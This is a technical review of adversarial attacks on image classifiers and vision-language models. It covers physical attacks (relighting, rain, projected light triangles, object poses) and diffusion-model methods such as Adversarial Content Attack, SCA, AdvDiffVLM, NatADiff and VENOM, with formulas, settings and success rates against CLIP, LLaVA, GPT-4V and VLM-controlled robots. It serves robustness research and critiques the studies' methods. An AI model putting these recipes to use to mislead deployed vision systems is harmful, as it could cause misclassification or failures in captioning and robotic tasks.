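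The photographs are also easy to classify. Liu and colleagues chose pictures with clear objects, so the models start at 93% accuracy or more, well above CLIP's usual accuracy on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, gave CLIP all 80 COCO category names to choose from. Hu, Chen and colleagues mention both the 80 names and the 30 tested categories, so it is unclear which list they used. Errors would be harder to cause with the shorter list.

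Two teams produced nearly all of this evidence. Chengyin Hu and Yiwei Wei co-wrote the rain, triangle and wrinkle papers. The wrinkle paper uses the same 300-image design and reports accuracy losses of 32 to 54 points. Liu, Ruan and two others worked on both the relighting attack and AdvDreamer. An independent group, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), found a similar weakness outside CLIP. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, they aimed an optimised spotlight at the workspace of robots controlled by vision-language models, and the robots' task success rate fell to zero.

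The edited photographs also cause errors in larger systems that use the same image encoders. LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, answered 68% of questions about the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48% with optimised relighting, 38% with rain and 24% with the triangle, although the attackers had optimised the images only against CLIP's labels. Rain reduced LLaVA's accuracy more than relighting did, even though the two were about equally effective against CLIP's own classifications.

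### The triangle in a real room

Zhao and colleagues also projected the triangle onto real objects, using a flashlight, a coloured transparent sheet and a piece of paper with a triangular hole. Real sheets can't produce every colour, so they first recorded how each sheet's colour looked through the camera and started the search from those colours. They ran the search on frames from a video of the unlit object, marked the triangle's three angles with a protractor, cut the paper template and filmed the object again with the light on it. They filmed with a phone on a tripod, and each video lasted 5 to 7 seconds.

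The success rate was the share of frames that the model mislabelled. It was higher for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than for OpenAI's CLIP. This reverses part of the digital result, in which OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest model to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced each prediction fit the physical result. In the videos, the light shifted these regions away from the object for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP, but they stayed on the object for OpenAI's CLIP.

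The trial shows that a cheap light can cause errors in a real room, but because the comparison was with unlit objects, it doesn't show that the shape has to be carefully chosen. Filming the same objects under an arbitrary triangle of light of the same colour and size would separate the effect of the search from the effect of coloured light alone.

### Does a bright triangle count as natural?

Sharp-edged triangles of coloured light are rare in everyday photographs, and they resemble a sticker more than a change in the weather, although Zhao and colleagues chose them partly because they consider them natural-looking. Liu and colleagues reported naturalness scores alongside accuracy, but the main results for the rain and triangle attacks include only accuracy.

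An unrestricted adversarial example should still get the right label from people. A half-transparent patch that covers at most 5% of the picture will rarely prevent this, but a larger one might. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the maximum radius from 0.2 to 0.3 of the picture's shorter side fooled CLIP more often, but they rejected that setting because the light began to look like something blocking the view.

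The list of labels may also cause some of the errors, because COCO's categories include "kite" and "umbrella", and a bright triangle looks a little like both. In one published example, Meta-CLIP labelled a bed as a kite after the triangle appeared on the picture. In others, systems that describe images mistook a swan for a kite and a tyre for a pink umbrella. In such cases, the model may be recognising a plausible second object rather than failing to recognise the first. Counting the wrong labels would show how often this happens, and removing "kite" and "umbrella" from the list might prevent it.

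### Turning the object

AdvDreamer, the attack by Ruan and colleagues, changes the pose of an object in a single photograph. Its six parameters are three rotation angles, a horizontal and a vertical shift, and a scale. AdvDreamer cuts the object out of the photograph and fills in the background behind it with a diffusion model. A second network builds a 3D model of the object from this one view, and AdvDreamer renders it in the new pose. Another diffusion model then puts the object back into the scene and adds suitable shadows.

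Each step can introduce errors, such as a melted shape or an object floating in the air, and an unrestricted search would favor images that contain them. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network to score how realistic and physically plausible an image looks, using 120,000 examples that GPT-4o rated and volunteers corrected. In each of 15 rounds, CMA-ES takes the ten poses that most reduce CLIP's probability for the correct label and updates its search using the five that look most natural.

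The attack was tested on 300 ImageNet photographs in 30 categories. The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The "random" column averages ten random poses per photograph, "sampled" averages ten poses drawn from the distribution that CMA-ES found, and "centre" uses the single pose in the middle of that distribution.

| Model | Original | Random | Sampled | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
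| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.4 | 61.7 | 50.9 | 15.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 18.7 |

The larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones. The largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their accuracies at the centre pose are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues had suggested that larger models might resist relighting better, because EVA-CLIP lost only 14 points. But their four models also differed in training data, whereas the three here all come from the OpenCLIP project.

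The poses also fool models that weren't used to find them. Images built against OpenCLIP lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 85.3% to 29.7%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that image-text training data contain too few unusual poses, which would make different models fail on the same ones.

To check that the pose itself causes the errors, Ruan and colleagues took 12 real objects from homes and traffic, searched for a bad pose for each, and filmed the objects in those poses. OpenCLIP labelled all the ordinary photographs correctly and all the generated images incorrectly. It labelled 51.3% of the 3,807 frames of the real objects correctly. They attribute the higher accuracy on real frames than on generated images to camera settings and to differences between generated and real images. Flaws in the generated images, such as melted edges, are a plausible part of the explanation. The poses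 still caused many errors on real objects, although thousands of frames of 12 objects are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate objects would be.

### How much does the search add?

AdvDreamer lowers OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 80 points, and random poses alone lower it by 35. The relighting attack lowers it by 51 points, and random lamps alone lower it by 26. The main results for rain and triangular light don't include a comparison with random changes, so it's unclear how much random rain or a randomly placed triangle of light would lower accuracy.

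Even the random rows for relighting and pose don't isolate how much an evolutionary search adds. They measure random settings without any selection, while the optimised rows show the result of many attempts on the same photograph. A fairer baseline would be random search, which tries the same number of random settings and keeps the one that is worst for the model. If one random triangle in 20 fools CLIP on a particular photograph, a hundred random triangles would include at least one success 99.4% of the time, and the genetic algorithm can test about 10,000.

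If random search did nearly as well, the attacks would be easier to carry out than they appear, because an attacker would need only time and access to the model's outputs. Settings that flip the label would also be common enough to come up by accident. If random search did much worse, the failures would be confined to rare combinations that someone has to look for deliberately.

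## How do diffusion models turn a real photograph into an adversarial one?

An attacker first finds the latent from which the diffusion model would regenerate the photograph, then changes that latent slightly and generates a new image from it. With Adversarial Content Attack, an early method of this kind, 88% to 93% of the regenerated ImageNet photographs fooled the classifier used to guide the changes.

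Most of the evidence concerns ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Two later methods, AdvDiffVLM and CloakDiff, use CLIP's image encoder to steer the editing, but their main tests measure the captions and answers that larger systems produce. These tests don't show how often an edited photograph changes CLIP's own zero-shot label.

### Finding the latent behind a photograph

The standard diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting latent can lead to many pictures. A variant called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) leaves out the fresh noise, so each starting latent leads to exactly one picture and the steps can run backwards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) call this reversal DDIM inversion in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of diffusion-based attacks.

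One backward step takes a latent z_t to a slightly noisier one, z_{t+1}:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

z_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · x̂ + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε

Here ε is the noise that the network predicts in z_t, and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The first line removes the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture, x̂. The second mixes the same noise back in at a slightly higher level. Generation uses the same two lines with t − 1 in place of t + 1.

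The reversal is approximate. An exact reversal would need the noise that the network predicts at z_{t+1}, which the program hasn't reached yet, so the program uses the prediction at z_t instead. The two predictions are almost the same when the steps are small, but every step leaves a slight error.

Text prompts make these errors worse. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of these attacks, makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. To strengthen the prompt's influence, it combines them as

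ε̃ = w · ε(prompt) + (1 − w) · ε(empty)

With the usual w of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the first prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the second. This amplifies small errors, which can cause visible flaws in the regenerated photograph.

### Adversarial Content Attack

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) corrects these errors in a first stage called image latent mapping. A captioning model writes a prompt for the photograph. DDIM inversion then runs with w = 1, which turns off the amplification, and the program records the latent at each of 50 steps. It then regenerates the picture at w = 7.5, adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt ten times at each step so that the result is close to the recorded latent.

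This redrawing hardly affects classifiers by itself. Ten ImageNet models mislabelled an average of 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.4% of the redrawn ones, so almost all the errors under attack come from the deliberate changes.

The second stage, adversarial latent optimisation, adds a change δ to the starting latent. It leaves the prompt embeddings alone because they preserve the picture's meaning and the quality of the reconstruction. The attack looks for the δ that maximises

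L = cross-entropy(f(x), y) − 0.1 · (mean squared difference from the original)

The cross-entropy term is the loss of the classifier f for the correct label y, and the second term discourages large changes. The attack takes ten steps and keeps each value in δ within ±0.1. This L-infinity limit is small, since values in the starting latent have a standard deviation of about 1, but it applies to the latent and doesn't limit how much any pixel can change.

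The main difficulty is computing the gradient, which would have to pass back through 50 runs of a large network and would need more memory than a graphics processor has. Chen and colleagues replace the derivative through all 50 runs with a constant. A noisy latent is a mixture of picture and noise, in which the picture has weight √α_t. If the noise is treated as fixed, raising a value in the latent by 1 raises the corresponding value in the clean picture by 1/√α_t, or about 14.58 at the noisiest level. Their "skip gradient" is the classifier's gradient for the finished picture multiplied by this number.

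The number makes no difference, because the attack rescales the gradient and then uses only its signs. In effect, the attack works out how each part of the finished picture should change to make the classifier less accurate, and pushes the same part of the starting latent in that direction. This ignores how the push changes the diffusion network's predictions, even though those changes redraw the content. The attack regenerates the picture before each new step, so it can correct a poor guess.

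The result stays realistic mainly because of the diffusion model, which has learned what photographs look like, together with the fixed caption and the limit on δ. None of these checks that the original object is still there. Chen and colleagues show a few cases in which the main subject changed, and suggest that inaccurate captions caused this. The attacked pictures scored higher than the originals on all five automatic measures of image quality, but those scores wouldn't reveal a changed subject, since an attractive picture of the wrong animal could score well too.

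Chen and colleagues' attack transfers better to other classifiers than Adversarial Colour Enhancement, the colour-curve method. Its average success rates on them were 54% to 59%, compared with 12% to 15% for the colour curves. The attack is not unusually strong against the model it was built on, since the colour curves fooled the same four classifiers about 99% of the time.

### Keeping more of the original

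DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), also optimises a latent, but it uses the diffusion model's attention maps to guide the changes. Self-attention maps record which parts of a picture belong together, so DiffAttack keeps them close to the original's to preserve the layout. Cross-attention maps link regions to words in the caption, and DiffAttack disrupts them so that the diffusion model itself no longer recognises the object.

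The paper describes this as an "implicit" ensemble attack on both the surrogate and a zero-shot CLIP classifier. That description is generous, because Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder but has no CLIP image encoder. Disrupting its attention maps therefore doesn't directly lower the cosine similarity that determines CLIP's label.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, change the inversion itself. They argue that even small changes to a DDIM latent can alter a picture's meaning, and show an example in which a woman sitting in a sled disappears. Their method keeps the fresh noise that DDIM leaves out:

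1. Add independent random noise to the photograph at every level, which gives a series of noisy versions x₁ to x_T.
2. At each level, ask the diffusion model for its average prediction μ of the next, cleaner version.
3. Store the noise that would take the sampler from μ to the version already in the series: z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ) / σ_t, where σ_t is the amount of noise the sampler adds at that step.

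Replaying the stored noise reproduces the photograph without small steps. Every z_t contains information about the photograph, as does the starting latent, so changing the starting latent disturbs the picture less. SCA needs only 10 to 20 steps, guided by a more detailed caption from a multimodal language model.

Pan and colleagues also replace the skip gradient, which they consider too crude. They shift the starting latent slightly in several random directions, regenerate the picture each time, and use the results to estimate which direction makes the classifier more likely to fail. This change raised SCA's success rate against a vision transformer from 59.6% to 89.0%. The skip gradient worked better in Adversarial Content Attack, which fooled the same model on 87.7% of images, probably because SCA takes fewer steps and constrains the picture more tightly, so a crude change to the starting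 latent has less effect.

SCA's pictures stay much closer to the originals than Adversarial Content Attack's do. Their average distance on LPIPS, which compares two images' features in a pretrained network, was 0.14, compared with 0.60 for the older attack. The two methods transfer about equally well, with average success rates within 0.6 points of each other for every surrogate when the white-box result is excluded. SCA's averages appear higher because they include that result and the older attack's don't.

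SCA's reported speed also warrants some caution. SCA took 9.85 seconds per image, compared with 125 for Adversarial Content Attack. The older attack's second stage ran 500 denoising steps in 65 seconds, about 0.13 seconds each. At that pace, SCA's ten rounds of ten steps would take 13 seconds, more than its reported total, even before any inversion or random nudges. Faster code, or stopping as soon as the label changes, probably explains part of the gain.

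Pan and colleagues use CLIP only to measure whether SCA's images keep the meaning of the originals. The adversarial and original images' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This doesn't show whether CLIP would still label the adversarial images correctly, because a difference of 0.03 between two classes can decide a label.

An attacker can also change the generator instead of the latent. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the diffusion model's weights for each photograph, using LPIPS to keep the result similar. This fooled a face-recognition network on 99.2% of 500 images. They also tried copying part of another person's latent into the original, choosing the part that mattered most to the classifier. That method needs no gradient through the diffusion model and succeeded about 99% of the time. But the task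 was to identify people, and a face with features from someone else may no longer have a clear true label.

### Early steps or late steps?

A diffusion model sets the layout and main shapes in its early steps and fills in detail in the late ones. An attacker who wants to change the content therefore has reason to intervene early, but early latents are mostly noise, and a classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients for them. Late latents are clear enough to classify, but by then only fine detail is left to change.

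In *SemDiff*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame this trade-off for the unnatural patches in earlier attacks, which concentrated on the late steps. They give the classifier x̂, the estimate of the clean picture from the inversion formula, instead of the noisy latent. In the early steps, x̂ is clearer than the latent, so its gradient is more useful.

SemDiff changes features in the deepest layer of the denoising network, where they represent broad attributes such as pointed ears or a smile. For each attribute, a small network learns which features to shift. One training signal comes from CLIP. If the text changes from "dog" to "dog with pointed ears", the image's embedding should move in the same direction as the text's. A second signal favours shifts that also fool the target classifier.

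SemDiff then adjusts the weights of several attributes together, with a penalty on large weights. An auxiliary classifier must still assign the original label, as in Song and colleagues' GAN attack. SemDiff starts from random noise rather than a real photograph, but the same kind of editing could be applied after inverting a photograph.

On ImageNet, SemDiff made a ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label on 98.5% of images and a vision transformer on 97.4%. In a test with faces, attributes trained to fool the classifier succeeded every time, with an average weight of 0.17. Ordinary attributes needed an average weight of 0.41 and succeeded only 76.6% of the time. Some attributes make the image look more like the wrong class. To make a classifier label a dog as a cat, for example, SemDiff can add cat-like fur, cat-like ears and a shorter snout. If it adds enough of these features, people may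 also be unsure what the animal is, even if another neural network still labels it a dog.

*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that inverts a photograph and intervenes only in the last five of 50 steps. Until then, the prompt names the object's true category, which preserves its shape. In the last five steps, the prompt names a similar category suggested by ChatGPT. Using the wrong category throughout deformed a lorikeet, and the attack failed with the true category throughout.

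ObjectAdv also uses the cross-attention maps to find the object, and restores the rest of the image to the original. The table compares white-box attacks on ResNet-50 in the ObjectAdv paper's test of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The typical change is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, calculated from the reported peak signal-to-noise ratios.

| Attack | Success rate | Typical change | Seconds per image |
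|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 89.9% | 47/255 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 90.0% | 32/255 | 125.3 |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 19/255 | 29.9 |
| ObjectAdv, last five steps | 99.2% | 10/255 | 15.2 |
| ObjectAdv, last step only | 100.0% | 12/255 | 4.5 |

The one-step version fooled the classifier every time, so changing detail alone is enough to make an undefended ResNet-50 mislabel an image. But changing only detail also makes the attack more like an ordinary pixel attack. Its changes are larger than the usual limit of 4/255, particularly on the object, but much smaller than those of Adversarial Content Attack. Its high success rate is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail when the content of a picture changes.

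### Editing with CLIP's encoders

*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvDiffVLM, an attack meant to make a system describe one picture as if it were another. The attacker starts with a target caption, such as one about a skateboarder, and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image of it. The attack then edits an unrelated photograph until its CLIP embedding is similar to that of the generated image.

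The program adds noise to the photograph up to about a fifth of the full schedule and then removes it, without using inversion. Adding so little noise preserves the layout and keeps the attack in the late part of the denoising process, where CLIP can still interpret the picture.

At each denoising step, the attack modifies the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable according to the diffusion model. The score equals the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by √(1 − α_t). AdvDiffVLM adds a second direction:

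score = −ε / √(1 − α_t) + s · ∇ Σ wᵢ · cos(φᵢ(x_t), φᵢ(x_target))

The φᵢ are four CLIP image encoders, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The factor s sets the strength of the attack, and the weights wᵢ are lower for encoders whose similarity is changing quickly, so that all four advance together. (The equations in the paper give the added term a minus sign, which would push the picture away from the target.)

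On its own, this process concentrates visible traces of the target in a few places. To spread them out, the program keeps restoring small patches from the original, most often in the areas that matter most for recognising the object. It repeats the whole procedure ten times.

Guo and colleagues tested the edited ImageNet photographs on systems that describe images. They counted a success when the description included the target's main object:

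| System | AdvDiffVLM | Strongest pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.6% | 47.8% |
| Img2LLM | 43.8% | 40.6% |

UniDiffuser uses one of the four CLIP encoders, so the attacker had access to part of the victim. LLaVA uses another CLIP encoder, which may explain why it was the easiest of the rest to fool. The pixel attacks were limited to perturbations of 16/255. AdvDiffVLM had no such limit, but its images were slightly closer to the originals on LPIPS. Against GPT-4V, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37 of 100 images and the pixel attack on 35, a difference too small to show which is stronger with that sample size.

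CloakDiff, from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, combines CLIP guidance with the inversion-based methods. It encodes a photograph as a latent, tunes the empty prompt as Adversarial Content Attack does, and edits the picture with three aims:

- bring its embedding in CLIP ViT-B/32 closer to that of a target picture
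- move its cross-attention maps away from the original's, to break the link between regions and words
- keep its self-attention maps close to the original's, to preserve the structure

CloakDiff also places more of its 20 sampling steps late in the process, at low noise levels, where Lu and colleagues argue that errors grow fastest. Compared with the ordinary DDIM schedule, this reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.131 to 0.109 and made LLaVA's captions less like the originals. A separate network hides the original photograph inside the edited one so that its owner can recover it, which suits the method's purpose of protecting privacy.

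Lu and colleagues measured success by how little a model's caption for the edited picture resembled its caption for the original. One measure was BLEU-1, roughly the share of words the two captions have in common. For LLaVA, BLEU-1 was 53% with CloakDiff and 59% with AdvDiffVLM. For Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, it was 51% with CloakDiff and 69% with AdvDiffVLM. CloakDiff's pictures were also closer to the originals, with about half the LPIPS distance of AdvDiffVLM's.

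Word overlap is a poor guide to labels, however. Compared with the caption "a dog on the grass", "a cat on the grass" shares four of its five words but names the wrong animal, while "a puppy lying on a lawn" shares only two of its six words but names the right one. AdvDiffVLM's test is closer to classification because it checks for a particular object, but a description can name both that object and the original one. Both groups used ImageNet photographs with known labels, so running the edited versions through CLIP with the 1,000 class names would give the missing success rate.

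## How do diffusion models generate adversarial images from nothing but noise?

The attacker starts from random noise, prompts the diffusion model for the true class, and at each denoising step pushes the unfinished picture towards a wrong label. With one such method, NatADiff, classifiers that the attacker hadn't used mislabelled 64% of the images on average, although they would probably have mislabelled many of them without any attack.

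Most of this work targets ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A method called InSUR provides the most direct evidence on CLIP. Its images, generated to fool one CLIP encoder, fooled five others between 28% and 63% of the time, in a test that probably used about 40 images.

### Adding the victim's gradient to the score

Like AdvDiffVLM, NatADiff and similar attacks add a second direction to the score of the noisy picture x_t at each denoising step. The attacker wants pictures that show the true class y, such as a tiger, but that the victim gives a wrong label ỹ, such as toilet paper. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of such a picture is proportional to a product:

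p(x_t | y, ỹ) ∝ p(x_t | y) · p(ỹ | x_t)

Here p(x_t | y) is how probable the noisy picture is among pictures of tigers, and p(ỹ | x_t) is the victim's probability for toilet paper. The formula assumes that y and ỹ are independent given the noisy picture. This holds if ỹ is the victim's label for that picture, because the label depends only on the picture. If ỹ is the label for the finished picture, the assumption is only an approximation.

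Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient gives the new score:

score = −ε̃ / √(1 − α_t) + s · ∇ log p(ỹ | x_t)

The first term comes from the diffusion model, and ε̃ is that model's noise prediction with the prompt's influence amplified. The gradient in the second term comes from the victim. The number s sets the strength of the attack because it is the exponent on the victim's probability. If the victim's probability for toilet paper doubles, the picture's weight doubles when s = 1 and grows by a factor of 1,024 when s = 10.

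AdvDiff, the method from Dai and colleagues, applies this idea after each ordinary denoising step. It also adjusts the starting noise by generating a finished picture, computing the victim's gradient for that picture and adding a multiple of the gradient to the noise. It then generates the picture again from the adjusted noise. This shortcut is much like the skip gradient in Adversarial Content Attack.

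AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8% of its ImageNet pictures and took about nine seconds to generate each one. The pictures transferred poorly to other models, fooling ResNet-152 in 20.5% of cases and Inception-v3 in 14.9%. A variant that lowers the probability of the correct label, instead of raising the probability of a chosen wrong one, increased these rates to 52.0% and 42.7% but made the pictures look worse. Dai and colleagues found that the older *AdvDiffuser* (2023), which runs projected gradient descent during sampling, altered textures much more visibly than AdvDiff.

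### A small perturbation in disguise

AdvDiff generates a picture from noise, with no original photograph. Without the attack, the same starting noise would have produced another picture, and the two are often nearly identical. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) generated both versions and measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.08, compared with 0.14 between SCA's edited photographs and their originals. Typically, the attacker has in effect generated an ordinary picture, such as one of a tiger, and added a faint pattern to it, though the study also found that the attack badly distorted some pictures.

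Collins and colleagues explain this as a compromise between the two terms of the score. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images, while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. For an ordinary classifier, that region is usually a tiny distance from any realistic image, as attacks limited to small perturbations show. The sampler can therefore satisfy both terms without drawing anything that looks like toilet paper. Non-adversarial guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns, so its gradient is more likely to change the picture's content.

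Collins and colleagues tested how fragile the images are by averaging ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each one. The attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2% for classifier guidance with randomly chosen targets, from 99.4% to 14.5% for projected gradient descent, and only from 99.3% to 96.6% for NatADiff's strongest version.

However, this test doesn't cleanly separate small perturbations from changes of content. AutoAttack, a standard set of small-perturbation attacks, still succeeded 79.4% of the time. NatADiff also had an advantage because it uses transformed copies while generating its images.

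### How NatADiff adds features of the wrong class

NatADiff is based on the observation that classifiers make natural errors because they often rely on surroundings or incidental features that tend to accompany a class. In one ImageNet-A photograph, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, and the gradient for "snowplough" is concentrated on the bus and the snow. NatADiff therefore tries to add visible features of the wrong class to the picture while leaving the true class recognisable.

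For a tiger that the victim should label as toilet paper, one denoising step works as follows:

1. Predict the noise with an empty prompt, with "tiger", and with "toilet paper and tiger".
2. Combine the three predictions into one, ε̂.
3. Use ε̂ to estimate the clean picture, and decode the estimate into pixels.
4. Run the victim on several transformed copies of the estimate, average its scores, and compute the gradient that raises the log-probability of "toilet paper".
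5. Scale the gradient to length 1, use it to adjust ε̂, and take the denoising step.

Collins and colleagues call the combination in step 2 adversarial boundary guidance:

ε̂ = ε(empty) + (1 − μ) · w · [ε(tiger) − ε(empty)] + μ · w · [ε(toilet paper and tiger) − ε(empty)]

Each bracket is the direction in which a prompt moves the picture. With μ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary text guidance towards "tiger". Collins and colleagues used w = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, which gives the "tiger" direction a weight of 6 and the mixed direction a weight of 1.5. The mixed direction comes from the diffusion model alone, so it can add features that many classifiers associate with toilet paper, rather than a pattern that fools only one.

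SemDiff uses the clean estimate in step 3. The transformed copies in step 4 weaken the fine-grained part of the gradient, because a faint pattern that works on one copy tends to fail on a rotated or cropped one. The remaining gradient is more likely to correspond to a visible feature.

These changes can push the picture into a region where the diffusion model no longer produces realistic images. NatADiff counters this with time-travel sampling. After a denoising step, it adds enough fresh noise to return to the previous noise level, then denoises again so that the diffusion model can repair the picture. It performs each step between levels 800 and 500, on a scale of 1,000, five times. This increases the number of denoising steps from 200 to about 440, each with three noise predictions. If the finished picture doesn't receive the target label, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up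 to five attempts in all.

The target can be a random class or one similar to the true class. To choose a similar class, NatADiff encodes the class names with CLIP's text encoder and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the true class's embedding. CLIP has no other direct role in the attack decisions, and NatADiff never uses CLIP's image encoder as a surrogate or victim.

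In ablations with random targets, the full NatADiff method succeeded on 56.8% of images, averaged over nine classifiers. Success fell to 48.7% without the transformed copies and to 52.1% without boundary guidance. Plain classifier guidance reached 39.0%, so much of NatADiff's advantage doesn't depend on mixing the two classes in the prompt. One likely reason is that the plain version applied the victim's gradient only in the last fifth of the noise schedule, when mostly fine detail is left to change, while NatADiff began at level 700.

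Raising μ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the average to 69.5%, but some pictures then contained both objects or only the wrong one. A later section covers whether people still see the true class at μ = 0.2.

### How well do the images transfer?

In the main experiment, Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per run, at about 103 seconds per image on one graphics card. They tested the images on nine ImageNet classifiers, none of which was CLIP. Two of the nine had been trained to resist small pixel changes. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The column for the other eight classifiers was calculated from the individual results and measures only transfer.

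| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other eight | All nine | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 8.2% | 18.4% | 0.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 6.9 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 14.2 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 78.8% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 96.8 |
| Classifier guidance, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 39.0% | 13.5 |
| Classifier guidance, similar target | 99.9% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 13.5 |
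| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% | 56.8% | 103.1 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 103.1 |

AutoAttack hardly transfers. The same eight classifiers mislabel 5.7% of the unaltered photographs, so the attack adds only 2.5 points. NatADiff with similar targets transfers best, but it also causes the easiest kind of mistake. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that similar targets can lead to subtle errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

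The comparison also favours attacks that start from noise. The 5.7% baseline is for real photographs, whereas classifier guidance and NatADiff use pictures that Stable Diffusion generates from a bare class name. Such names can be ambiguous, and Stable Diffusion may draw the wrong thing. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 40% of ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures generated from ImageNet names. Even after they removed ambiguous names, the figure was 72%.

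The results for plain classifier guidance suggest a similar problem. With random targets, its average transfer rate was between 31% and 35% whether the surrogate was ResNet-50, Inception-v3 or a large vision transformer. A faint pattern made for one classifier shouldn't transfer so evenly. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers would mislabel roughly 30% of the generated pictures anyway. This would also explain why the attack still succeeded 35.2% of the time on ResNet-50 after cropping and rotating.

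If the baseline is about 30%, NatADiff accounts for about 35 points of the 64.3%. That is still far more than plain classifier guidance adds, but it makes NatADiff's lead over Adversarial Content Attack uncertain, because that attack starts from photographs that the classifiers nearly always label correctly. Running all nine classifiers on unguided pictures from the same prompts and starting noise would settle the question.

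Collins and colleagues also report that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those from classifier guidance. They measured this with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two image collections in a pretrained network; lower values mean greater similarity. With random targets and the ResNet-50 surrogate, NatADiff's distance from ImageNet-A was 77.3, compared with 92.4 for classifier guidance. But the version with similar targets, which transfers best from ResNet-50, had a distance of 95.9, slightly worse than classifier guidance at 92.7.

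The study reports an even higher average success rate for NatADiff, 73.2%, with a large vision transformer, ViT-H, as the surrogate and random targets. Collins and colleagues discount this figure because visible artefacts in the images inflated it.

### Changing the prompt instead of the picture

SD-NAE, from Lin and colleagues, leaves both the starting noise and the denoising procedure alone. It changes how the diffusion model represents the class word. Before the text encoder reads a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat", it converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. SD-NAE adjusts only the list for "cat", written e, by minimising

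loss = L(F(G(z, e)), target) + λ · R(e, e₀)

G generates an image from the fixed noise z, and F is the victim model. L is small when F predicts the target label. R measures how far e has moved from its original value e₀, and keeping it small helps preserve the word's meaning. Lin and colleagues found they could often leave R out, because 20 small optimisation steps can't move e very far.

Lin and colleagues ran the attack 200 times, using ten easily recognised classes and 20 starting noises for each. ResNet-50 had labelled every initial picture correctly, so none of the successes came from Stable Diffusion's ordinary mistakes. A run counted as successful only if a human check found that the picture still showed the intended class. SD-NAE succeeded in 43.5% of runs, compared with 20% when the attack changed the whole encoded prompt and 10% when it changed the starting noise. They suggest that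 gradients weaken as they pass back through the many denoising steps to the noise. Changes to the whole encoded prompt may be wasted on padding, the meaningless tokens that fill up a short prompt.

The careful selection makes the 43.5% rate more informative than a higher rate without it, though the test covered only ten classes and the pictures were only 128 pixels wide. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues ran SD-NAE on 466 classes, the surrogate model, ResNet-50, mislabelled 55.2% of the pictures, and Inception-v3, which the attack hadn't used, mislabelled 57.3%. If an attack fools another model more often than its surrogate, it has probably damaged many of the pictures. The researchers found that nearly half were invalid and concluded that the apparent transfer was misleading.

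### Controlling the strength of the attack

VENOM, their own method, adds the victim's gradient as AdvDiff does but controls it more carefully. It replaces each new gradient g with a running average:

v_t = β · v_{t+1} + (1 − β) · g

The noise level decreases during generation, so v_{t+1} is the average from the previous step. With β = 0.5, the latest gradient makes up half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. This averaging smooths out sudden changes of direction.

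VENOM also turns the guidance off as soon as the victim gives the target label, and back on if later denoising restores the correct label. After two failed attempts, the guidance stays on throughout. This switch accounts for most of the improvement in image quality. It lowered the FID from 36.1 to 15.1 by itself, while the running average alone lowered it only to 32.5.

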